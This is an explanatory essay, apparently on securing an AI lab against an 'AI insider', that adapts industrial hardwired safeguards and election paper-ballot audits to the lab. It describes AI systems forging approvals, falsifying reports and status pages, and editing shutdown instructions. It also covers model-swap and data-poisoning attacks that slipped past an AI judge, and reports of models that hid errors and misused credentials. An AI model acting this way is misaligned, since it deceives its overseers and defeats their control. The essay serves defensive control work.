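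Leaving the key in "program" is an understandable mistake, because it saves an engineer a walk whenever the settings need changing. But the switch also had a design weakness. It relied on the controller's own software to read the key's position and restrict commands accordingly. Analysts who took the attack software apart found that it could install a back door that would accept commands whatever the key's position. A relief valve doesn't depend on software in this way, and neither does a switch that physically disconnects the wire used for writing to memory.

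In March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) spread through Norsk Hydro's computers worldwide. The Norwegian aluminium company refused to pay and had to run some of its plants by hand while it rebuilt its systems. Its smelters kept producing metal, but the division that presses aluminium into shapes for particular customers had stoppages at several plants because it had lost the connection to its production systems. The company estimated that the attack cost several hundred million kroner (tens of millions of dollars), most of it in this division.

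The difference between the two parts of the business is probably due to how much information the work requires. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and its crew can keep it going with what they know and can measure. A worker at a press needs to know which shape to make, in which alloy and for whom, and manual controls don't provide that information. An AI lab is closer to the press, since nearly everything it does depends on data that people can't see or handle directly.

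### Starting from the worst consequence

No company can replace all its software with springs and switches, so it has to decide where they are worth using. Idaho National Laboratory proposes starting from the worst thing that could happen, a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Brent Stacey, one of the laboratory's directors, described it in testimony to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in July 2016. The method assumes that a sufficiently skilled attacker who targets a company will get in.

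First, the company names the event it can least tolerate, such as a power cut that affects a large share of its customers for eight days or more. It then traces the functions and equipment that event depends on. Third, staff work out what an attacker would have to do to cause the event through those systems. Finally, they change the design so that the attack can no longer succeed. The change may be digital, but it can also be a physical barrier or a new operating procedure.

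For a city's water supply, the worst event might be the loss of its main pumps for months. A relay connects each pump's motor to the grid, and an attacker could destroy the motor by switching the relay at the wrong moment. Roxey's box blocks that command whichever route the attacker took into the control system, including routes nobody has thought of. This is the method's main attraction for a lab worried about its own AI, because the models in OpenAI's tests found ways out that the company had not known about.

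However, one of the method's assumptions may not hold for an AI insider. Stacey argued that attackers will probably know the digital technology better than the owner does, but that the owner should use its better knowledge of its own engineering and processes. An AI system that writes a lab's code and reads its design documents could know those processes as well as the staff do. The staff would then need to keep some knowledge out of its reach, or rely on barriers that work even if the system fully understands them, such as relief valves.

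### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The July 2016 hearing concerned a bill by Senator Angus King of Maine and three colleagues. They wanted the national laboratories to study whether older technology could protect the most critical parts of the power grid. King mentioned that the US Naval Academy had resumed teaching navigation by the stars because a sextant can't be hacked.

The witnesses supported the bill's aims but had doubts about manual control. Robin Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute said that utilities had added complexity to the grid on purpose and that it had made the supply more reliable, though he agreed with King that it also created more points of attack. Stacey called a return to large-scale manual control "simply not feasible". He wrote in his testimony that digital control brings renewable energy onto the grid, improves service in rural areas and keeps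 costs down by balancing supply and demand.

King and his co-sponsor Martin Heinrich wanted analog devices and human operators at a few critical points, and in their opening statements they had denied that the bill was about "dumbing down the grid". Limiting the change to a few points answers most of the efficiency objection, but it makes the choice of points very important. Manning also warned that any change to such a complex system, even one meant to simplify it, can have unexpected effects, and recommended trials first.

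Skilled people were also scarce. Senator Bill Cassidy relayed an expert's estimate that only 500 to 1,000 people worldwide specialised in securing industrial control systems, and that tens of thousands were needed. Duane Highley, who ran an electricity cooperative in Arkansas, called the shortage severe but not insurmountable. Hoffman said her department was working with two universities to train engineers and helping utilities arrange to lend each other experts.

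The shortage of security specialists is one reason to use simple devices, because a plant doesn't need a specialist to maintain a relief valve. But operating by hand takes people who know the equipment, and a company that automates will gradually lose that knowledge unless its staff practise. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes an appendix called "Day Without Automation".

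People also make mistakes, and more manual work gives them more opportunities to do so. According to Manning's written testimony, most cybersecurity incidents at the time were not malicious, and he counted user errors and incorrect documentation among these. Keeping hardwired limits in place for staff is a good safeguard, since a relief valve also protects the vessel from a tired operator's mistakes. False instructions to operators are harder to guard against, because an AI insider that can't open a breaker itself may still be able to send someone to open the wrong one.

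King's bill took three and a half years to become law. The Senate passed a second version in December 2018, days before that Congress ended. LegiScan's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) shows that the 2019 version was not enacted as a separate bill. Congress instead included the programme in the defence authorisation act that became law on 20 December 2019.

The final text was weaker than the 2016 bill, which called for "researching, developing, testing, and implementing" technology to isolate control systems and listed analog and nondigital systems first. The final version, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, called only for an evaluation of technology and standards. It authorised $11.5 million and required the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress on the feasibility of each method within two years of the first spending.

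The government does not appear to have published a conclusion about analog controls. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) lists 20 new categories of vulnerability, model designs for secure control systems, a searchable table of more than 75 standards and a national engineering strategy. None of these shows whether analog controls work or what they cost. The department's web page about the task force describes the final report as "coming soon". Congress may have seen unpublished results, since the law protects information that companies share under the programme from disclosure. For now, supporters of analog controls can cite what happened in Ukraine as evidence, but not the study that Congress ordered in response.

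### Switches and interlocks in an AI lab

The most direct equivalent in an AI lab is a manual power disconnect, a lever that physically separates a group of computers from their electricity supply. It has to sit between the backup batteries and the computers, because otherwise the batteries will keep the machines running after someone pulls it. It must also have no remote control that could close the circuit again. The lever stops every program on those machines, including one that would ignore a shutdown command, but it can't stop a copy running in another data centre.

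The financial cost of suddenly stopping a training run can be modest. Labs regularly save the run's state so that they can resume it after a fault, and if they save it every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour of work plus the time needed to restart. It is harder for someone to decide to pull the lever, because most of the evidence for doing so will appear on a screen that the AI system may be able to alter.

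An independent instrument can expose some false reports from an AI system. Suppose a lab has 10,000 AI chips that each draw about a kilowatt, and puts an analog power meter on the supply cable. If the AI system reports that the chips are idle and the meter shows 8 megawatts, the report is false. But a hidden job on 50 chips would add only 50 kilowatts, half a percent of the full load, which would be hard to notice among normal fluctuations. The meter also can't distinguish a sabotaged training run from an unsabotaged one, because both use the same amount of power.

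Key switches suit equipment whose settings rarely change, such as the device that caps outbound data from the network holding the model weights. If a switch physically disconnects the circuit for writing new settings or firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), somebody has to walk to the device to change them. To avoid what happened with Triton, staff should keep the key elsewhere and regularly check the switch's position. Using key switches across a whole data centre would be tedious, since updating 5,000 servers by hand at three minutes each would take 250 hours.

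Ordinary industrial interlocks work almost unchanged on laboratory machines directed by an AI system. A door contact can cut the power to a robot arm when a person steps inside its cage, and a thermal fuse can disconnect a heater that gets too hot. A lab can also limit how much of a dangerous ingredient a machine can use by loading only a small bottle. These measures work the same way whether the AI system is hostile or has made a mistake. But an interlock that responds only to heat will not stop a machine from making a toxic compound at a safe temperature.

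Hardwired devices work well when the danger is a physical quantity that should never exceed a certain level. A paper from CAE Community, a network of US colleges that teach cybersecurity, similarly distinguishes engineered controls, which protect a physical process, from firewalls and encryption, which protect data, access and networks.

Most of the harms that an AI insider could do in a lab concern information. A forged approval or false test result takes no more space or electricity to store than a genuine one, so a spring or fuse cannot respond to the difference. Someone has to compare the record with another one that the AI system could not have changed. Theft of the weights is a partial exception, because a hardware cap on outbound data can delay it.

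## Paper ballots and the audits that check vote-counting software

Election officials in the United States check software against records it could not have altered, and few others do so as often or as rigorously. American ballots can carry dozens of contests, so computers usually count the votes. People with access to those computers could alter the count. Keeping the machines offline helps less than it seems to, because staff have to load the list of candidates into each machine before every election. Researchers have shown that malicious software can spread on the cartridges staff use for this (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020, *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*), much as Stuxnet reached Natanz in files that people carried. Many states therefore keep the votes on paper and check some of the paper by hand. They can calculate how many ballots they need to check,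 but the calculation assumes that the paper recorded the votes correctly.

### Software independence

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a test for voting machines that does not require inspecting the code. A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. Such a system may still produce a wrong result, but the error must be detectable.

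In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) restates the definition as a thought experiment in which you can secretly replace any software in the voting system with your own. If you could then change who wins without fear of discovery, the system is software-dependent. An AI insider that writes and maintains a lab's code has nearly the same power.

A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test because there is no second set of records to compare with the first. Rivest and Wack mention a machine that officials thought could store 10,000 votes but that could store only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. If there had been a paper copy of each vote, they could have counted those copies instead.

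A voting system has what Rivest and Wack call strong software independence if officials can correct a detected error in the outcome without holding another election. Paper does not guarantee this. If the law does not accept the printed copies as official ballots, officials may discover that the result is wrong but have no lawful way to correct it.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Testing a machine before an election shows only how it behaved during the test, and certifying its software shows only that the machine runs the approved version, including any bugs. Rivest and Wack also rejected a proposal to have two electronic systems from different vendors check each other, because the result would still depend on software.

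The definition covers only whether the result matches the choices people made. Rivest excludes software that influences the choice itself, such as by showing one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters, because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. An AI system that persuades a manager to approve something would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

### What people have to do with the paper

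A paper ballot helps only if the voter checked what it says, officials kept it safe and someone later looks at it.

A voter who fills in an oval with a pen checks the ballot while marking it. People make mistakes with pens, but no software comes between the voter and the mark. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on paper, which the voter usually carries to a separate scanner. A voter who uses one has to read the printed ballot to know what it says.

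Somebody could add, remove or swap ballots between the vote and the audit, so officials seal the boxes and record who handles them. Inge Fryklund's audit guide for the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world, requires a complete chain of custody. Auditors also need a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each box. Staff should compile it without relying on the voting system, because its software could leave a box out. Appel and colleagues want a separate audit of the seals and logs. They describe custody rules as uneven and often inadequate, though straightforward to fix.

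Paper ballots can't reveal anything unless someone examines them. Rivest still counts a system as software-independent if officials skip the audit, because the ballots are available to anyone who wants to check. He and Wack had earlier taken a stricter view, warning that if checking is too difficult, software independence quickly turns into dependence. The stricter view is more useful to an organisation that wants to know whether its own records are safe, since an unread archive gives it little protection.

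### Working through a risk-limiting audit

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly drawn ballots with a stated maximum chance, called the risk limit, of confirming a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 5%, if the reported winner lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. The risk limit is not the probability that the reported result is wrong. Auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. They don't need to know whether an error came from an attack, a bug or a misfed sheet.

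Officials have to commit to the machine results before anyone knows which ballots they will draw for the audit. Otherwise an insider could correct the records for those few ballots and leave the rest false. Some officials roll dice in public to produce the starting number for a random-number generator, so observers can repeat the selection on their own computers.

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 55,000 votes for Alice and 45,000 for Bob. The margin is 10 points, and the risk limit is 5%.

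**Drawing ballots without machine records** is called ballot polling. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, introduced the method of the same name, which Stark (2022) describes as the simplest and most widely tried form. Auditors start with a score of 1. For each Alice ballot they draw, they multiply the score by her reported share divided by one half, or 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1. For each Bob ballot, they multiply it by 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. They stop when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

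If the race were really a tie, the gains and losses would balance on average, and the chance of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20. If Bob had won, it would be smaller still. But if Alice really has 55% of the votes, a typical hundred ballots multiply the score by 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1.65. It takes about six such hundreds to reach 20. A good approximation for the average number of ballots is

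2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin²

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln(20) is about 3, so the answer is 6 ÷ 0.01, or about 600 ballots. Some audits will finish earlier and others much later, depending on the draw. Lindeman and colleagues estimated such workloads by simulation, and *ATHENA Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) later calculated them directly. The two sets of figures differed by 0.13% on average.

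In a ballot-comparison audit, the machines supply a record of how they read each ballot sheet, and auditors can find the sheet that belongs to each record. The auditors first check that the records add up to the reported totals. Then they draw sheets at random and check whether each one matches its record.

If a machine records a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice, her apparent lead grows by two votes, because she gains one and he loses one. A false lead of 10,000 votes therefore requires at least 5,000 such errors, or 5% of all ballots. The chance of drawing 59 ballots at random and finding none of these errors is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. So if all 59 ballots match their machine records, the audit can stop.

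In practice, auditors need a small allowance for error. Under the bare formula, a single Bob ballot recorded for Alice would force a full hand count, even if a clerk had just pulled the wrong sheet from the box. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes on the method, shows how to include an allowance. With a 4% allowance, the audit needs 61 ballots if they all match, 75 if one is a Bob vote that the machine recorded as blank, and 127 if one is a Bob vote recorded for Alice. Appel and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 7 divided by the margin, or 70 ballots here, which presumably leaves some room for such errors.

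The two methods need different sample sizes because of random variation. Auditors who only draw ballots must distinguish a real lead from chance. After n draws, Alice's expected lead in the sample is n times the margin, while the random variation in that lead is about √n. The lead stands out clearly once n times the margin is a few times √n, which happens when n is a few times 1 ÷ margin². Auditors who compare ballots with records look for mismatches, so it doesn't matter whether they happen to draw more ballots for Alice or for Bob. If the outcome is wrong, the share of mismatched ballots must be at least half the margin, so the auditors can expect to find a mismatch within about 2 ÷ margin draws.

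| Margin | Ballot polling, 5% risk limit | Ballot comparison, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 30 |
| 10 points | 600 | 60 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 120 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 600 |

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit must sample. Sixty matching ballots are about as convincing in a state with ten million voters as in a town with ten thousand, so the same arithmetic appeals to anyone with a large archive of records to check.

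Comparing individual ballots with their machine records requires machines that can link each record to its sheet without revealing who cast it, and many older ones can't. As a compromise, auditors can count whole batches by hand and compare each count with the machine's total for that batch. This is also hard with older systems, which generally do not export batch totals in a usable form, according to Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020). Auditing by batch also takes much more work. Stark (2023) calculates that Georgia's 2022 batch audit examined more than 231,000 ballot cards, whereas a method he proposes would have needed about 1,300.

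### Whether voters check the printout

All these calculations assume that the paper ballots are correct. If a ballot-marking device prints "Bob" after a voter chose Alice, the scanner and the auditor will both record a vote for Bob, so the audit will find no discrepancy and only the voter could notice the error.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested how often voters notice when a machine prints a choice they didn't make. The researchers set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines bought on eBay and modified to print ballots. The 241 participants voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot, believing the study was about how easy a new machine was to use. The screen always showed a participant's choices correctly, but the printout always changed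 one of them. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and staff recorded who complained.

Of the 91 participants who had no prompting, 40% looked at the printout and six (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong. In a survey afterwards, 7.8% described the error. The researchers gave the other 150 participants various kinds of help.

| Help given | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
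|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

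Eleven of the 30 people in the group with the sign never noticed it. Spoken instructions worked better after the ballot had printed than before, but in most groups the improvement was modest. Only the combination in the last row raised the reporting rate by a statistically significant amount. That result is encouraging, but it comes from 21 people who were voting for candidates a computer had picked at random, and they may have checked carefully because the names were unfamiliar. Bernhard and colleagues warn that voters' own lists might not work as well.

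Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured separately whether voters check their printed ballots and whether those who check notice changes. In their mock election in Houston, only 25 of 108 participants examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 found at least one alteration. Instructions on the screen and from the staff raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. Participants were also more likely to check a ballot with five contests than one with forty. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, then required participants to check, and the participants made only four mistakes across 1,440 contests.

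Voters seldom look at their printed ballots, but those who do can still miss changes. In Ann Arbor, only about one in five of the unprompted people who looked at the sheet noticed the error, compared with three in four in Houston. The Houston participants all had a list of the candidates they were supposed to choose, and on some ballots the researchers had altered 40% of the contests. In Ann Arbor, 23 of the 25 people who heard that the paper was the official record looked at it, and four reported the error. The list probably explains the difference, because it gives people something to compare the printout with. Without one, they have to rely on memory and can easily read a plausible name and move on. A manager who reads an AI system's printed summary without any notes of their own is in much the same position.

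Voters may check their ballots no more carefully in real elections. Appel and colleagues cite research at a Tennessee polling place in 2018, where half the voters did not look at the printed ballot at all and the rest spent an average of four seconds on a sheet with at least 18 choices. Some voters may not know there is anything to check. In the Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots*, fewer than half the participants realised that the printed paper was the vote officials would count.

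### The dispute over ballot-marking devices

Appel and colleagues argue that no audit can repair an election in which the machines printed the wrong votes. Malicious software might, for example, change 5% of the ballots. If one voter in ten checks carefully and half of those notice the change, 0.25% of voters, or one in 400, will ask for a new ballot. The other 4.75% of votes stay changed, and since each changed vote moves the margin by two votes, the margin is still wrong by 9.5 points.

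Voters who notice that a machine changed their vote can't prove it, because the ballot is secret and nobody else saw what they touched on the screen. Many will assume that they pressed the wrong name. If officials cancelled an election whenever one voter in 400 complained, a small group of liars could force the cancellation of any election they expected to lose. An investigation might find malicious software on a machine, but finding none would not prove that there had never been any. Even if officials were certain that the machines had altered votes, they would have no record to show who won.

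The three researchers conclude that software independence is too weak a standard because it does not specify who has to be able to detect the fault. They propose that a voting system should also be contestable, meaning that a wrong outcome always leaves evidence that the public can see, and defensible, meaning that officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome. Ballots marked by hand, stored securely and audited have both properties, but ballot-marking devices have neither, so the researchers would reserve the devices for people who can't mark a ballot with a pen.

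Defenders of the machines reply that the weakness is in the procedures, which officials can change. Kortum and colleagues note that their participants had little at stake, so real voters may check more often, and that a few alert voters can be enough to expose a faulty machine. The number of complaints depends on the margin and on how many voters notice. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that in a race with a 1-point margin, a polling place with 1,000 voters will get about 20 complaints if voters catch 80% of the altered ballots, and about one if they catch 20%. At the 6.6% they measured, the same calculation gives one complaint for roughly every 2,800 voters, and officials would probably attribute it to human error.

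Dan Wallach, a computer scientist, proposes a different defence in *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019). Officials would go to randomly chosen machines during voting hours, enter choices from a script and check the printout. Because they would have a record of what they entered, they would know that any error was the machine's. Kortum and colleagues support this but warn that an official working from a script may vote unusually fast, and malicious software could recognise the pattern and print correct ballots until the official left. They suggest that testers imitate the timing and choices of real voters.

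*Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019) rejects this defence. Appel and colleagues call the number of tests needed prohibitive, but that depends on the size of the contest. An attacker has to alter at least one ballot in 200 to overturn a 1-point margin, so 600 realistic tests would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one alteration. A state could run that many, but a county contest with 2,000 voters and the same margin would also need about 600. The attacker could also alter only the ballots of people who use large text or audio, who are less likely to spot a change. Testers would then have to imitate those voters in the right proportion.

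The machines also have benefits, since they can present a ballot in many languages and they let many people with disabilities vote without help. US law requires voting to be private and independent, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an advocacy group, notes that some voter organisations favour the machines for meeting that requirement. Kortum and colleagues point out that computers also lay out the blank ballots that people mark by hand. If a computer put the names in the wrong order, an audit would correct the count because a person reads the name beside the mark, but it could not recover votes in a contest missing from the sheet.

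The defenders have shown that officials could make an attack much more likely to be discovered, but not how to recover the true result afterwards. A test that catches a faulty machine doesn't reveal how the people who used it earlier had meant to vote. This problem matters much less when few people use the machines. In Maryland, 1.8% of voters did. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that to change a result there by half a point, an attacker would have to alter so many of those ballots that 1% of the machines' users would complain even if only 6.7% of the alterations were noticed. If everyone used the machines, voters would have to notice 80% of the alterations.

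### Georgia's hand tally in 2020

Georgia held the 2020 presidential election soon after introducing ballot-marking devices for all in-person voters. The first machine count put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of 5 million, or just under 0.3 percentage points. At a 5% risk limit, ballot polling would have required drawing roughly 750,000 ballots one at a time. Staff in the state's 159 counties instead counted every ballot by hand.

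The hand tally confirmed that Biden had won, by 12,284 votes. It also found several thousand ballots that four counties had left out of their first count, which reduced his lead. These were ordinary human mistakes that no one had suspected before the audit. A machine recount later set the final margin at 11,779.

This is strong evidence that the scanners counted the paper correctly, but not that the touchscreens printed what voters had chosen, because the staff were counting the printouts. Nobody has produced evidence that the machines altered votes, though the lack of widespread complaints is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. If Georgians noticed errors as rarely as the unprompted participants in Ann Arbor, software that changed the roughly 6,000 votes needed to reverse the result would have prompted only about 420 complaints from more than 3.5 million in-person voters.

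The hand tally did not settle the argument either. *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (Groves, 2026) describes six years of bitter dispute over how the state counts ballots, fuelled by attacks on the touchscreens from Trump and his allies. Some doubters would probably have rejected any count that Trump lost. Still, Appel and colleagues asked for defensible systems with this situation in mind, where the machines may have worked perfectly but officials could not prove it.

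### Paper and audits in 2025 and 2026

Most American voters now use paper in some form. By early 2020, more than 40 states used it for most of their voters. The latest voluntary federal guidelines for voting equipment include software independence as a principle. Audits vary more, and *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) distinguishes traditional audits from risk-limiting ones. A traditional audit usually checks a fixed share of ballots or precincts whatever the margin, so it tends to check more ballots than necessary after a landslide and too few after a close race.

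Sixteen states use risk-limiting audits, according to Texas secretary of state figures reported in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, after five years of pilots. The audit included a Senate race that James Talarico won by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes. With that margin and a 5% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would require checking about 420 of roughly ten million ballots, and a ballot-comparison audit about 50. Colorado's audit found no discrepancies, according to *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (Focal News, 2026).

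Georgia's audit was much larger, with staff hand-counting more than a million ballots across 20 contests. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports 99.98% agreement between the hand count and the scanners' count. As in 2020, this shows that the scanners read the paper correctly.

The political dispute has centered on QR codes, the square patterns that Georgia's machines print beside the voter's choices and that the scanners read. Voters can't read the codes, so they can check only the text. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the federal Election Assistance Commission to amend its guidelines so that they advise against counting votes from such codes, except for voters with disabilities. Georgia's legislature had already passed a ban due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but it failed to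 find a replacement, and in June lawmakers delayed the ban until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). Less than two weeks before early voting began in October, the executive director of the State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and prohibit the codes (Groves, 2026, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*).

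Removing the QR codes would make the count easier to understand, because scanners would read the same marks or words that voters can. But auditors already read the text and compare it with the scanners' count, so an audit can detect a code that disagrees with the text. An audit can't detect a machine that prints the wrong name in both the code and the text, and banning QR codes wouldn't fix that.

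## Paper and other fixed records in an AI lab

An AI lab can use paper much as election officials do, by keeping a second record that its software cannot change and later comparing it with the electronic one. It can't do this for everything, since its computers may log millions of events a day. The facts most worth recording this way are the ones people rely on to decide what may run, who may change it and how to stop it.

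### Which facts to fix

| Fact | What goes on paper | What staff later compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Who approved what, when and for which purpose | The approval shown in the lab's software |
| Approved model | Hashes of the weights and settings | Hashes of the files the computers load |
| Test results | A hash of the raw results and a printed sample | The figures in the report |
| Permission changes | Who or what gained access, to what, and who granted it | The current list of permissions |
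| Shutdown | Who may order it, the steps and the phone numbers | What happens in a drill |

An approval record has to identify the exact document that the manager approved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a manager signs a page with only the words "training run approved", nobody can later tell which version of that documentation the manager read. Adding the documentation's hash to the page identifies the version.

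Raw test results are the model's actual answers and the score for each one, before anyone summarises them. They matter because models have misreported their own work. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI described unreleased models that hid errors and misused credentials. Staff are more likely to find a hidden error if, before the model writes its report, they save the raw results in a form it can't alter.

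Permission changes are also worth recording on paper, because the software will attribute a change made with someone else's password to that person. A busy lab makes too many changes to write them all down, but it could limit the paper record to permissions that would let an AI system edit approvals, raise the cap on outbound data or use the keys that sign official files.

Shutdown instructions are easy to overlook as a record because they look like a manual. OpenAI says it can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But somebody has to know how to give the order, and an AI system that can edit the staff handbook could change the steps or the phone number. A printed card beside the power disconnect avoids this, with the smaller problem that it goes out of date when people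 change jobs. Drills would expose an old number. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI, recommends drills for other reasons too.

### One record from start to finish

Suppose a manager has approved a model whose weights fill a one-terabyte file. A short second file holds the settings, such as the model's standing instructions, the tools it may use and its safety filters. Two engineers each compute a hash of both files on separate offline machines. Their hash programs come from different suppliers and include no code written by the lab's AI. They work in the secure room that already holds the weights, because carrying a copy elsewhere would create another chance to steal it. At two gigabytes a second, each machine takes just over eight minutes to hash the large file.

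SHA-256, a common hash method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people write as 64 letters and digits. The engineers have to compare all 64 characters, because the first eight have only about 4.3 billion possible values. An ordinary graphics card could try that many variations of the short settings file in seconds and find one whose hash starts with the same eight characters.

If the two machines agree, one engineer copies the hashes by hand into a bound book with numbered pages, and the other reads them back. They add the file names, the date and what the manager approved the model for. Both sign, so that one careless or dishonest person can't make an entry alone. A gap in the page numbers would show that someone had torn a page out. The engineers strike out mistakes with a single line, so the original stays readable. The book goes into a safe, and a copy of the page goes to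 a different keyholder in another building.

Before the model starts, and at unannounced times afterwards, two people take out the book and compute the hashes again. If an AI system has edited the settings since the approval, the new hashes won't match those in the book. They also won't match after what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate one with it. The researchers consider hashes and signed copies at each stage of development the most promising defence against such swaps.

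Engineers cannot directly compare the hash in the book with a running model. The computers spread the model's weights across many chips and often convert the numbers to a more compact format, so a hash of the chips' memory would differ from the one in the book even if nobody had tampered with anything. Engineers can instead hash the file immediately before the computers load it, from a drive that physically blocks writing, but they then have to trust the loading software. A hash shown on a status page is not reliable evidence if the AI system could edit the page.

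Harmless changes also produce mismatches. Saving the settings file with one extra blank line gives it a new hash, and if this happens every week, staff will learn to accept mismatches without checking them. The lab can keep settings that change often in a separate file, and require a new page in the book whenever anyone changes the approved file.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the engineers measured. If someone had already poisoned the training data, both machines would compute the same correct hash of a poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned data can leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Inspecting the data before training may not reveal the poisoning either. They describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

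Written statements have the same weakness, so the engineers shouldn't copy a claim such as "passed all safety tests" from an AI system's summary. They should record what they did and saw themselves, for example that they ran 40 tests on a particular machine and the model passed 38. A false entry can still help investigators, because the AI system can't later change the record of what it reported that day.

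### How many records to check

The two people with the book can check one model in a few minutes, but a lab with 100,000 archived records can't check them all this way. Random sampling works if false records are common. If 1% of a very large archive is false, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the false records is 0.99ⁿ, so 299 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Records in the archive | False records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
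|---|---|---|
| Very many | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 2,950 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 95,000 |

If only one record is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of the archive that staff check. For a 95% chance in an archive of 1,000 records, they would need to check 950, so they might as well check them all. In a larger archive with the same rate of false records, staff can check a smaller share and have the same chance of finding at least one, because there are more to find.

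Sampling suits elections because a cheat usually has to alter many ballots to change who wins. In a lab, a single forged approval may be enough to start a dangerous training run. The lab should therefore check every critical record and sample only the routine ones. Checking every critical record is feasible if the lab approves only a few dozen large runs a year. As in an election audit, staff should draw the sample with dice, and only after the records are fixed.

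These figures assume that checkers recognise every false record they look at. If they notice only half, they need about 598 checks instead of 299. If they notice one in five, roughly the rate among the unprompted people in Ann Arbor who looked at their printed ballots, they need about 1,500. A checker therefore needs something independent to compare the record with, such as the page in the safe or a repeat of the test.

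A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find nothing, the share of false records could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. After 299 clean checks, an archive of 100,000 could still contain about 1,000 false records. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company used to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the document that sets out how its models should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the reviews found nothing that its existing checks had missed. That is sensible for common faults, but planted documents can be very rare. If 250 were hidden among ten million, staff would have to read about 120,000 documents to have a 95% chance of coming across one, and would then have to recognise it.

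### What digital records still trust

New entries can be added to a write-once log, but old ones can't be changed. An optical disc can enforce this physically, because the laser marks it permanently. Many storage systems enforce it in software, so the lab has to trust whoever can change the settings. Either way, the log holds only what the logging program sends to it. If an AI system stops that program for ten minutes or gives it false information, the log will preserve the gap or the false information. Numbering the entries makes gaps easier to notice.

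A log also has to be usable, because an untampered log that takes three weeks to search may explain a theft of model weights but won't prevent it. Guidance from the NSA and its allies treats secure storage and a strategy for detecting threats as separate requirements. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes newer advice, from August 2026, that includes a tool for checking whether an organisation's logs are usable and timely.

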